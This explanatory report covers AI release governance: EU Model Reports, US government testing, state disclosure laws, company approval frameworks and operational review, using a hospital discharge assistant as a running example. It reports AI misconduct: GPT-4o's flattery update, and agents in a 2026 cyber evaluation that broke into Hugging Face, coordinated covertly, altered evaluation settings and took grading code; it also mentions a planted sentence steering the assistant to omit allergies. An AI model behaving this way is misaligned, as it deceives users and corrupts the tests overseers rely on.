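Signatories submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office. The Code also limits this report to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people.

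In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail and how it decided to proceed. The report also includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The examples are important because a low score can be misleading. If a model fails a test of hacking ability because the testing software crashed, the score alone will make the model look harmless, but an official who reads the output might notice the crash.

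The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days, but it has to send an interim report straight away with its reasons for thinking the model is safe to release and any major changes to the wider risks. People could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full test results.

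Developers, not the AI Office, decide whether to release a model. Under the Code, they commit to proceeding only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. The authorities have much more power after release. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the most extreme available measure and notes that a structured dialogue with the developer may come first. The AI Office prepared to use its enforcement powers, which include fines, from 2 August 2026, but still regards technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission.

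Recall works best for a model that customers reach through the developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. The developer can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded. A recall would also affect the hospital, whose clinicians would suddenly have to write 8,000 summaries a month by hand.

The United States relies on agreements with individual companies. On 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements between NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

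For government testing, the developer shares the model itself, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what it is capable of. Testing can take place in classified settings and include experts from other agencies. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Government testing provides stronger evidence than a company's own report because officials can run tests that the company didn't think of or would rather avoid.

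NIST says the purpose is to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements", and mentions no power to delay or refuse a release. If CAISI found a serious danger, it could tell the company and the rest of the government, but the agreement alone wouldn't stop the launch. The tests also concern national security, so customers can't infer from CAISI's involvement that a model is reliable at ordinary work.

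### What developers have to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report includes summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in the model's system card.

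SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A model that got one dose in a thousand wrong in every hospital in California might well harm more than 50 people, but the law wouldn't require its developer to report that.

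SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally without releasing them. Large developers send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will largely follow the Californian rules. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026. The version the legislature originally passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, so the law is now mainly about disclosure.

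European developers have a weaker duty to inform the public. Signatories to the Code publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive details.

None of these arrangements gives outsiders the power to approve a model before release:

| Arrangement | What the developer shares | When | With whom | Can the recipient block release? |
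|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation for customers | A description of the model, and further information on its limits if asked | At release; answers normally within 14 days | Organisations that build on the model | No, but they can choose another model |
| EU Model Report | The case for release, test results and sample outputs | By release, or up to 15 business days later | AI Office | Not in advance; the Commission can seek restriction or recall afterwards |
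| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Before or at release | The public | No |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Before or at release, from 2027 | The public | No |
| US testing agreements | The model, often with fewer safeguards | Before release, and sometimes after | CAISI and other federal experts | NIST mentions no such power |

### How much companies disclose

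Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The scores are for models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists these and the other models scored.

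The average fell by 17 points in a year, but some of that drop may reflect changes in scoring rather than greater secrecy. The researchers added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter, so a company that disclosed the same information could have lost points. Participation is also difficult to compare. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves fell from 74% to 30%, but among the nine companies scored in both years, the number fell only from nine to seven.

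Some gaps are clear under any scoring method. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, received no points for basic information about their models, such as size and components. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which reports the scores, placed all five companies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in the middle. It suggests that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This explanation is plausible and fits another of the paper's results, that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open. Perhaps business customers ask more questions before they buy, which would be a good reason for the hospital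 to ask too.

A high score doesn't mean a model is safe or its test results are useful to a hospital. The Index also covers subjects such as training data and environmental impact, so a company could gain many points without publishing any new test results.

An average also can't show whether the documents arrive in time. In 2025, several well-known products came out before their cards:

- OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February.
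- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March and published a model card on 16 April.
- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

OpenAI's reason makes some sense if a card is meant to warn the public about new dangers, because a less capable model is unlikely to create them, but it makes little sense for deployers. OpenAI initially offered GPT-4.1 only through its interface for software developers, so its main users were organisations building products, which would have benefited most from a card. A deployer such as a hospital is also quite likely to choose a cheaper model over the most capable one.

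All four releases came before SB 53 took effect. A large developer that released a new frontier model in California today without the required report would break the law. But the law exempts access given primarily to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could try to argue that an "experimental" release doesn't count. The law also doesn't cover models below the computing threshold.

### The case for withholding results

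The most serious reason to keep results private is the risk of misuse. Suppose testers find a prompt that reliably makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Publishing the prompt would help other researchers confirm the problem, but it would also help anyone who wanted the virus. On a smaller scale, if the hospital's testers found that a hidden sentence in a referral letter made the assistant leave out allergies, the hospital shouldn't publish the sentence before fixing the fault. The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold dangerous details, but usually not to hide that a test took place or that the model failed it.

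Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Details of a model's design or training data can help a competitor copy it, and NIST recognises this in GV-1.2-001, which recommends balancing transparency about training data against "the proprietary nature of training approaches". The argument is much weaker for test results. A competitor could tell customers that a model gets 2% of doses wrong, but knowing this would do little to help it copy the model.

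Tests can also lose their value once people know the questions. Suppose a model would get a share *p* of the questions right without help, but has memorised the answers to a share *f* of them. Its score would then be:

score = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If a model would normally get 60% right but has memorised a fifth of the test questions, it scores 68%. The extra 8 points come from memory, and an outsider can't distinguish them from real improvement. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by publishing their method, the results and a few sample questions and keeping the other questions secret, but then nobody else can repeat exactly the same test.

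Compulsory publication could also discourage testing, because a company that has to publish every bad result has a reason not to look for one. The best answer is to require the tests as well as the results, as the Code does for systemic risks.

### The case for sharing them

Outsiders can find mistakes that the developer missed or preferred not to mention. A developer chooses which tests to run, how to score them and which model to compare against, and each choice can make a product look better. If the developer publishes its method, outsiders can question those choices even when they can't repeat the test.

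Deployers also have a practical need for the supplier's test results. The hospital can run its own tests, but it can't see how the supplier trained the model or what earlier versions got wrong. If the supplier already knows that version 3.2 confuses milligrams with micrograms in long documents, it could tell the hospital in one sentence. The pharmacists might need hundreds of hours to discover the same error, and patients could receive the wrong dose in the meantime.

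Sharing results between customers would also help. If five hospital groups each tested 600 drafts from the same product and found no dangerous errors, together they would have the 3,000 clean drafts needed to bring the upper bound down to one in a thousand. The combined result is reliable only if the groups use the same version with similar instructions and notes, and if groups with bad results share them.

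Outsiders could therefore use the hospital's own results. Its supplier would benefit from knowing that 27 of 600 drafts left out a stopped medicine, and patients' own doctors could watch for the same omission. The hospital can share these numbers without sharing any patient's notes.

### Giving different people different amounts

The usual compromise is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and a smaller, trusted group gets the sensitive details. *AI System Disclosures*, from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, describes this approach and includes government among the trusted groups. The EU has a similar system, in which the AI Office gets a full Model Report and the public gets a shorter version. Tiered disclosure is a reasonable way to address misuse, because officials can read about a dangerous test without the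 details being published online.

The developer generally decides what goes in each tier, which is a weakness. A company could call an embarrassing result sensitive, and the public would have no way of knowing. NTIA itself considers disclosure at the company's discretion less useful for accountability than standard, regular disclosure. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Developers could also publish a complete list of the tests they ran, including those with confidential results, so that readers would at least know what to ask about.

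The public also has to trust that someone compares the summary with the full report. If officials lack the time or expertise to make the comparison, a misleading summary can go uncorrected for months. An independent evaluator with access to both could publicly confirm that the two match, but its contract would have to let it report discrepancies too.

Governments also have their own interests. NIST says its agreements will help the government understand the "state of international AI competition". A government that wants its country's companies to win may be reluctant to publicise bad test results for their products, even if its testers do honest work.

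Tiered disclosure can easily leave deployers without the test results they need. The hospital isn't trusted with the full report, and the public summary mostly covers disasters unrelated to discharge summaries. A separate tier for customers would suit it better. Under a confidentiality agreement, the supplier could give the hospital error rates for summarising long documents, the number and type of documents tested, the exact version and settings, and known faults. The agreement would need an exception allowing the hospital to warn patients and other hospitals about a dangerous fault.

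## Release approval: who decides, on what thresholds, and what the decision covers

The hospital group now has a test report on its assistant. The next step is release approval, the decision to allow, limit, delay or refuse the assistant.

Release approval is easily confused with other signatures that a project collects at about the same time. In a test sign-off, the lead tester confirms that the team ran the planned tests and reported them accurately, which can be true even when the tests found dangerous errors. In a legal clearance, lawyers confirm that the group may send patients' notes to the supplier, but not that the assistant gets doses right. In a purchase approval, the finance department agrees to pay. The group could have all three on file without anyone having decided that the risk to patients was acceptable, because each signatory assumed that somebody else had.

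### Setting a threshold

In GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests that organisations set "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them in their "go/no-go" procedures for approving deployment. A performance criterion for the hospital might be the share of drafts with a dangerous error. An assurance criterion might be that pharmacists have checked at least 600 drafts. NIST gives no numbers, and the same threshold would be unlikely to suit both a hospital and a film studio.

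Suppose the hospital decides that no more than 1% of drafts may contain a dangerous medication error. It should write this limit down before testing starts, because people who have already seen a result of 1.2% may convince themselves that they had always intended a limit of 1.5%.

The hospital also has to specify whether it will compare the threshold with the measured error rate or with the upper bound on the true rate. Version 15 of the assistant's instructions produced two dangerous errors in 600 drafts, a measured rate of 0.33%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate was about 1.05%. With a threshold of 1%, version 15 would pass on the measured rate and fail on the upper bound. The upper bound is the better choice here because the purpose is to protect patients from an error rate that the test was too small to reveal.

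With 600 drafts, the upper bound is 0.5% for no errors, about 0.8% for one and just over 1% for two. The assistant can therefore pass with one dangerous error but not with two. The chance of passing depends on the true rate:

| True rate of dangerous errors | Chance of passing the 600-draft test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88% |
| 0.2% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 1% | 2% |

The rule is good at stopping a bad assistant, but about a third of the time it would also reject an assistant that makes one dangerous error per 500 drafts. The hospital can reduce these needless rejections by testing more drafts, but not by rerunning the same test until the assistant passes.

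A threshold of 1% would allow 80 dangerous errors a month across all 8,000 drafts. If clinicians caught seven in ten, 24 would get through. On two wards that together produce 300 drafts a month, the same threshold would allow three errors, of which about one would get through. The hospital therefore can't sensibly choose the threshold without also deciding how widely to release the assistant.

### Staged release and a plan to halt

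NIST mentions staged release in MG-1.3-001, the action on documenting trade-offs. In a staged release, an organisation gives a system to a small group first and widens access as the evidence improves. The same action covers risks beyond the organisation's tolerance, for which NIST lists mitigation, transfer and avoidance as options, but not acceptance.

Starting with two wards would reduce the number of errors and give the hospital more evidence about how often they occur. The two wards would produce about 900 drafts in three months. If pharmacists checked them all and found no dangerous errors, the hospital could add them to the 600 clean test drafts and lower the upper bound on the rate of dangerous errors to about 0.2%. At ten minutes a draft, the checks would take 150 hours. The result would mostly apply to wards with similar patients, so data from two surgical wards would be weak evidence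 about drafts for psychiatric patients.

Each stage needs its own decision. Otherwise a manager can add one ward in July and three more in August, until the whole group is using the assistant under an approval for two wards.

GV-1.3-007 suggests devising a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that "poses unacceptable negative risk". For the hospital, the plan has to cover who can switch the assistant off and how clinicians will write the letters without it. If each one takes 15 minutes to write by hand, two wards would need 75 hours a month, which their doctors could probably manage. The whole group would need 2,000 hours a month. If the group had already cut staff because of the assistant, the people authorised to switch it off might not dare to.

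Under MS-4.2-005, an organisation verifies and documents that it has incorporated the results of structured public feedback into decisions, including go/no-go decisions. For example, if patients' own doctors said in a focus group that they rely on the list of stopped medicines, the release decision should record what the hospital did in response, even if it did nothing.

### Who holds the authority

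None of the Profile's actions identifies who should have the authority to approve a release. NIST assumes in MS-2.3-003, the action on sharing test results, that somebody already has this authority. In MG-3.2-007, NIST suggests using the recommendations of boards or committees when deploying a system built on a third-party model, but somebody must still accept or reject them.

The hospital's project manager would be a poor choice to approve the release because the manager's success depends on the launch. The full board has the power but probably wouldn't read a pharmacist's report on 600 drafts. A sensible arrangement is for the chief pharmacist to recommend and the medical director to decide. The board could stop a release the medical director had approved, but would have to give written reasons for allowing one the director had refused. The group needn't use this arrangement for every system.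 GV-1.3-001 suggests factors for sorting systems into risk tiers, and a department head could approve a low-tier system such as one that drafts canteen menus.

The large AI developers have had to settle the same question, with much more money and potentially much more harm at stake.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, make the decision together. In-house experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officers then judge whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, but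 it also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then judges the remaining risk. The newer Frontier Governance Framework covers the company's legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

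At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026). Products built on the models go through separate reviews, so the hospital could learn nothing about the assistant from the approval of the model it rents. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a governance body must approve a safety case before a model with critical capabilities becomes generally available. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's stronger security standard but calls its governance section thin and too dependent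 on internal judgment.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft rates models on dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It can deploy a low-risk or medium-risk model with appropriate safeguards, while a high or critical rating leads to further review first, according to a company filing in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The first edition of the *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. Microsoft also has a central pre-release process for AI products generally, which its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* presents alongside NIST's four functions.

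| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else has a say | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts, through a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, informed afterwards; in some cases they must approve | The full report, the internal feedback and a public version |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's safety committee, which can delay a release | Reports on capabilities and safeguards; published findings |
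| Google DeepMind | Teams that prepare the safety case | Launch Review forum for models | AGI Futures Council, alongside the launch forums | The safety case |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates (2025 edition) | Internal audit and the board | Risk ratings before and after safeguards |

At all four companies, insiders decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's leaders are responsible for both safety and sales, so protection has to come from people who can see the decision and object to it. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. This is better than limiting the report to the two people who decide, but staff can't block a release.

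An approval body also depends on the people who do its assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### Thresholds that depend on competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its release rules. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it wouldn't release a model with more than a "medium risk", but it would now consider releasing even one with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. Anthropic made a comparable change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The current policy still has commitments to delay, but they mostly depend on what competitors are doing.

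Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument has some merit, because if three companies already sell models that can help with a certain kind of attack, keeping a fourth such model off the market prevents few attacks. But each company can make the same argument by pointing to the others, and the industry's threshold then moves towards that of its least careful member.

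As a partial safeguard, Anthropic requires both its board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report when this kind of reasoning, which it calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The hospital can't use the argument at all, since a patient who gets a wrong dose because of its assistant is no better off if other hospitals use similar software.

A high rating doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards, and an Astra model has since gone on sale.

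### The flattering update to GPT-4o

None of these thresholds would have caught the fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which made the model excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Standard test results looked good, and the small number of users who compared the update with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically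 report flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

OpenAI chose to release the update because the numbers were good, despite a vague unease about it. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery and let some users volunteer to try updates early. It concluded that no launch is small, after treating this one as a fairly subtle update.

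The user comparison was misleading, because people tend to like flattery, so the fault probably improved the score. The hospital could make the same mistake by asking clinicians how satisfied they are with the drafts. A version that left out stopped medicines would be shorter and quicker to read, and might well get better ratings.

A tester's unease shouldn't be enough to stop a release, since somebody is uneasy about almost every launch, but the decision-maker should at least have to respond to it. The hospital could have testers put their doubts in writing, even vague ones, and require the medical director to answer each one or order a test. If a pharmacist feels that the new drafts are "a bit too tidy", six people could spend an afternoon comparing them with the notes. A similarly short test might have caught the flattery in OpenAI's model before release.

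### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI at least made a decision about GPT-4o, whereas in the Microsoft case the approval body had no chance to make one. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021. The board was supposed to review models that crossed agreed capability thresholds before their first release.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had included an unreleased version of GPT-4 in the test without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

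Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that nobody had told OpenAI's board about the missed approval either. The independent directors learned of it from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Hagey also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

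Microsoft may have regarded the Indian trial as a test rather than a release, since it involved a small share of searches. But ordinary users were getting real answers, so for them the model was already in use. The hospital can avoid this ambiguity by requiring release approval as soon as output can reach a patient or a patient's doctor, even if the project team calls that stage a pilot, a trial or a soft launch.

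The case also shows that a review requirement achieves little if staff can turn a system on without a review. The hospital could set up the software so that nobody can switch the assistant on for a ward unless the assistant's inventory entry links to a current approval for that ward, which would also make it possible to answer Toner's question in seconds.

### Internal use

Some systems never reach a customer, so an organisation may never make a release decision about them. A developer can use its strongest model for months to write code and run experiments before selling it, or without ever selling it. Anthropic warns that a model an AI company relies on heavily could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

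Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, including any that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outsiders may therefore not learn about the risk until the company is already using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, in which the company tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour.

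For the hospital, internal use is usually more mundane. The IT department might let a few doctors try an unapproved version on real notes if they agree not to send the drafts. If one of them then pastes a draft into a letter, a patient's doctor will be relying on the output while the IT department still thinks it is running an experiment. A small internal approval could require the software to block copying, or could limit the trial to notes of patients who have already gone home with a signed summary.

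### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. A plan to halt, of the kind NIST suggests in GV-1.3-007, is then of little use, and an expiry date on the approval would have no effect, because the developer can only stop distributing the weights and warn people about a fault.

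If the hospital is wrong about the two wards, it can stop and check the letters it has sent, but a developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them, so it needs stronger evidence beforehand. The developer also has to assume that some users will retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and has to test a version retrained in that way.

A developer can still release a model in stages, provided the stages come before full publication. In MG-1.3-001, NIST links to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A developer can offer a model through its own computers for several months, watch how people misuse it and then decide whether to release the weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions from smallest to largest between February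 and November.

One good reason to publish weights is that the hospital could run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no supplier could change or withdraw it overnight. But the hospital would then have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

### Harm during testing

Release approval assumes that a system can't do much damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity abilities when some of them broke into Hugging Face. In an August investigation, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November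 2026).

A control placed only at release couldn't have prevented any of this, because the harm came from an evaluation, which is done beforehand to provide evidence for the release decision. The evaluation also damaged that evidence. A release authority can't put much trust in test scores if agents can change the test's settings and read how it is scored.

OpenAI's 2025 framework already went somewhat further than release. It requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. But finding out whether a model has reached the threshold requires testing it, so the tests need protection before the results are known.

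In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company planned to better secure its research environments and expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs and that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would put a decision well before release, when the company might not yet know what the model can do.

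The hospital's assistant is far less capable, but the same gap exists on a smaller scale. Suppose the team tests a version that can send prescriptions, using what it believes is a copy of the pharmacy system. If the real connection is still in place, the test orders real medicines. A one-page approval before the test could list what the assistant can reach, who is watching and how they would stop it. Somebody outside the team should test the connections to confirm they are closed.

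### The hospital's decision record

With invented details, the medical director's first decision about the discharge assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | GEN-014, discharge summary assistant; model version 3.2, instructions version 17, current note-fetching software |
| Decision | Approved with limits on 8 June 2026; use may start on 15 June |
| Decided by | Medical director, on the chief pharmacist's written recommendation |
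| Evidence | Full test report, received on 1 June |
| Threshold | Upper bound on dangerous medication errors no higher than 1% of drafts; set on 2 March, before testing |
| Result | None found in 600 drafts; upper bound 0.5%, or 0.56% allowing for errors that checkers miss |
| Scope | Two adult medical wards, about 300 drafts a month; drafting only |
| Not covered | Children's wards, because the test included only 40 children; sending anything to patients or the pharmacy |
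| Conditions | Software lists stopped medicines beside each draft; clinicians check no more than 15 drafts a shift; pharmacists check every signed summary against the notes |
| Doubts raised | A pharmacist wanted to know first whether clinicians miss errors late in a shift. The medical director decided to go ahead because pharmacists will check every summary, and asked for results by 1 September |
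| Trade-off accepted | Possibly one or two dangerous errors a month in drafts, in return for about 55 hours of clinicians' time |
| How to halt | The clinical safety lead can switch it off at once; only the medical director can allow it to restart |
| Expiry | 15 September 2026 |

The threshold and the result aren't enough to decide the release. The test also found that 4.5% of drafts left out a medicine that doctors had stopped, and the hospital hadn't set a threshold for omissions. The medical director could have set one then, but it would have been hard to choose a number impartially after seeing the result. Adding the list of stopped medicines addresses the known fault directly, and the hospital can set a threshold for omissions before the next test.

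An "approved with limits" decision also applies only to the versions in the record. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is a good reason not to exempt changes that look small.

The expiry date is stricter than a review date because the assistant stops unless somebody decides to renew the approval, whereas it would keep running if a review were missed. The medical director should make that decision by the start of September, so that the two wards know before the 15th whether they can keep using the assistant.

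## Operational review, and how it is kept separate from release approval

The medical director's approval for the two wards expires on 15 September. Before renewing it, the director needs to know how the assistant has performed on those wards since June, and the 600 test drafts can't show that. That evidence has to come from operational review, the repeated checking of a released system based on what happens in use.

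Monitoring collects facts, such as how many doses clinicians corrected last month. In a review, someone with the power to act compares those facts with what the hospital expected at release and decides whether to leave the assistant alone, restrict it or switch it off. If a hospital only monitors, corrections could rise for months without anyone being responsible for checking them.

### What NIST suggests after release

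Govern 1.5 calls for planned monitoring and periodic review, with clear responsibilities and a set frequency. The review covers "the risk management process and its outcomes", which is not quite the same as reviewing the system. A committee could therefore arguably comply by checking once a year that staff had completed the required forms.

The first action under it, GV-1.5-001, is narrower still. NIST suggests defining who is responsible for periodic review of content provenance and for incident monitoring. At the hospital, provenance mostly means that drafts have their AI label and link to the notes they came from. The group could assign both jobs without making anyone responsible for checking whether the summaries are correct.

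MG-4.1-002 fills most of that gap. It suggests monitoring released systems, particularly for confabulation and for weapons and cyber risks, and also evaluating whether the monitoring works, which is easy to skip. The hospital could test its monitoring by adding ten practice summaries with planted errors to the pile that pharmacists check each quarter and counting how many they report. Under MG-4.1-007, an organisation verifies that the people who handle reported problems can judge the system's performance and escalate quickly. A helpdesk worker who files "wrong dose in letter" under printing faults would fail that check.

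NIST also suggests setting specific criteria for deactivating a system and reviewing them regularly (MG-2.4-004), and having a procedure for escalating incidents that meet those criteria to the organisation's risk management authority (MG-2.4-002). It tags both actions only with Information Security, but repeated wrong doses are at least as good a reason to switch off the assistant as a security breach.

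The safety lead's trigger, three wrong doses with the same cause, shows why the criteria need regular review. Suppose a quirk of the software produces a wrong dose in one draft out of 2,000. The first two wards produce 300 drafts a month, so three wrong doses would take about 20 months. The whole group produces 8,000 drafts a month, which would include about four wrong doses. The trigger, which almost never fired in the trial, would then fire nearly every month, and the hospital would have to fix the quirk, accept repeated shutdowns or openly decide to tolerate it.

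MG-2.4-001 covers telling people about a shutdown, including the reasons, the workarounds and whom to contact. MG-2.4-003 adds a timeline for the repair. Clinicians who arrive for a night shift and find no drafts need that timeline to decide whether to wait or write their own.

### After an incident

Suppose a family doctor reports that a summary gave 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5. The safety lead switches the assistant off on that ward and finds the cause the same afternoon. An update to the patient record software had started writing the dose as "5.0", and the software that fetches the notes dropped the decimal point. The model and its instructions hadn't changed, and no test before release could have caught the fault, because the update came later.

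Two easily confused kinds of inquiry should follow. A post-mortem, which NIST suggests in MG-4.2-002, looks for the root cause, in this case the decimal point. An after-action assessment, the subject of MG-4.3-001, checks whether people followed the response process and whether it worked, including whether they told everyone who needed to know. It might find that the family doctor's first message had sat in a general inbox for three days while the ward sent about 15 more letters. A hospital that did only the post-mortem would repair the software, but messages like the doctor's would still go to the same inbox.

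MG-4.3-002 suggests tracking near-misses as well as errors. If two clinicians had corrected the same "50" earlier that week and the hospital had recorded the corrections and their cause, the safety lead could have found the fault before any patient's doctor saw it.

### The two decisions side by side

| | Release approval | Operational review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this version safe enough for this purpose on these wards? | Is it as safe in use as the hospital expected, and are the reasons for approving it still true? |
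| Evidence | The test report and any trial results | Checked samples of signed summaries, clinicians' corrections, complaints, incidents and near-misses |
| Decision-maker | Medical director, on the chief pharmacist's recommendation | Clinical safety lead, who reports to the patient safety committee |
| Timing | Before first use, before a change that the approval doesn't cover, and at expiry | Every month, and straight after an incident |
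| Powers | Allow, limit, delay or refuse; extend to more wards; permit a restart | Leave running, restrict, pause or switch off; send back for a new approval |
| Usual weakness | Pressure from a launch date | Boredom after months without a problem |

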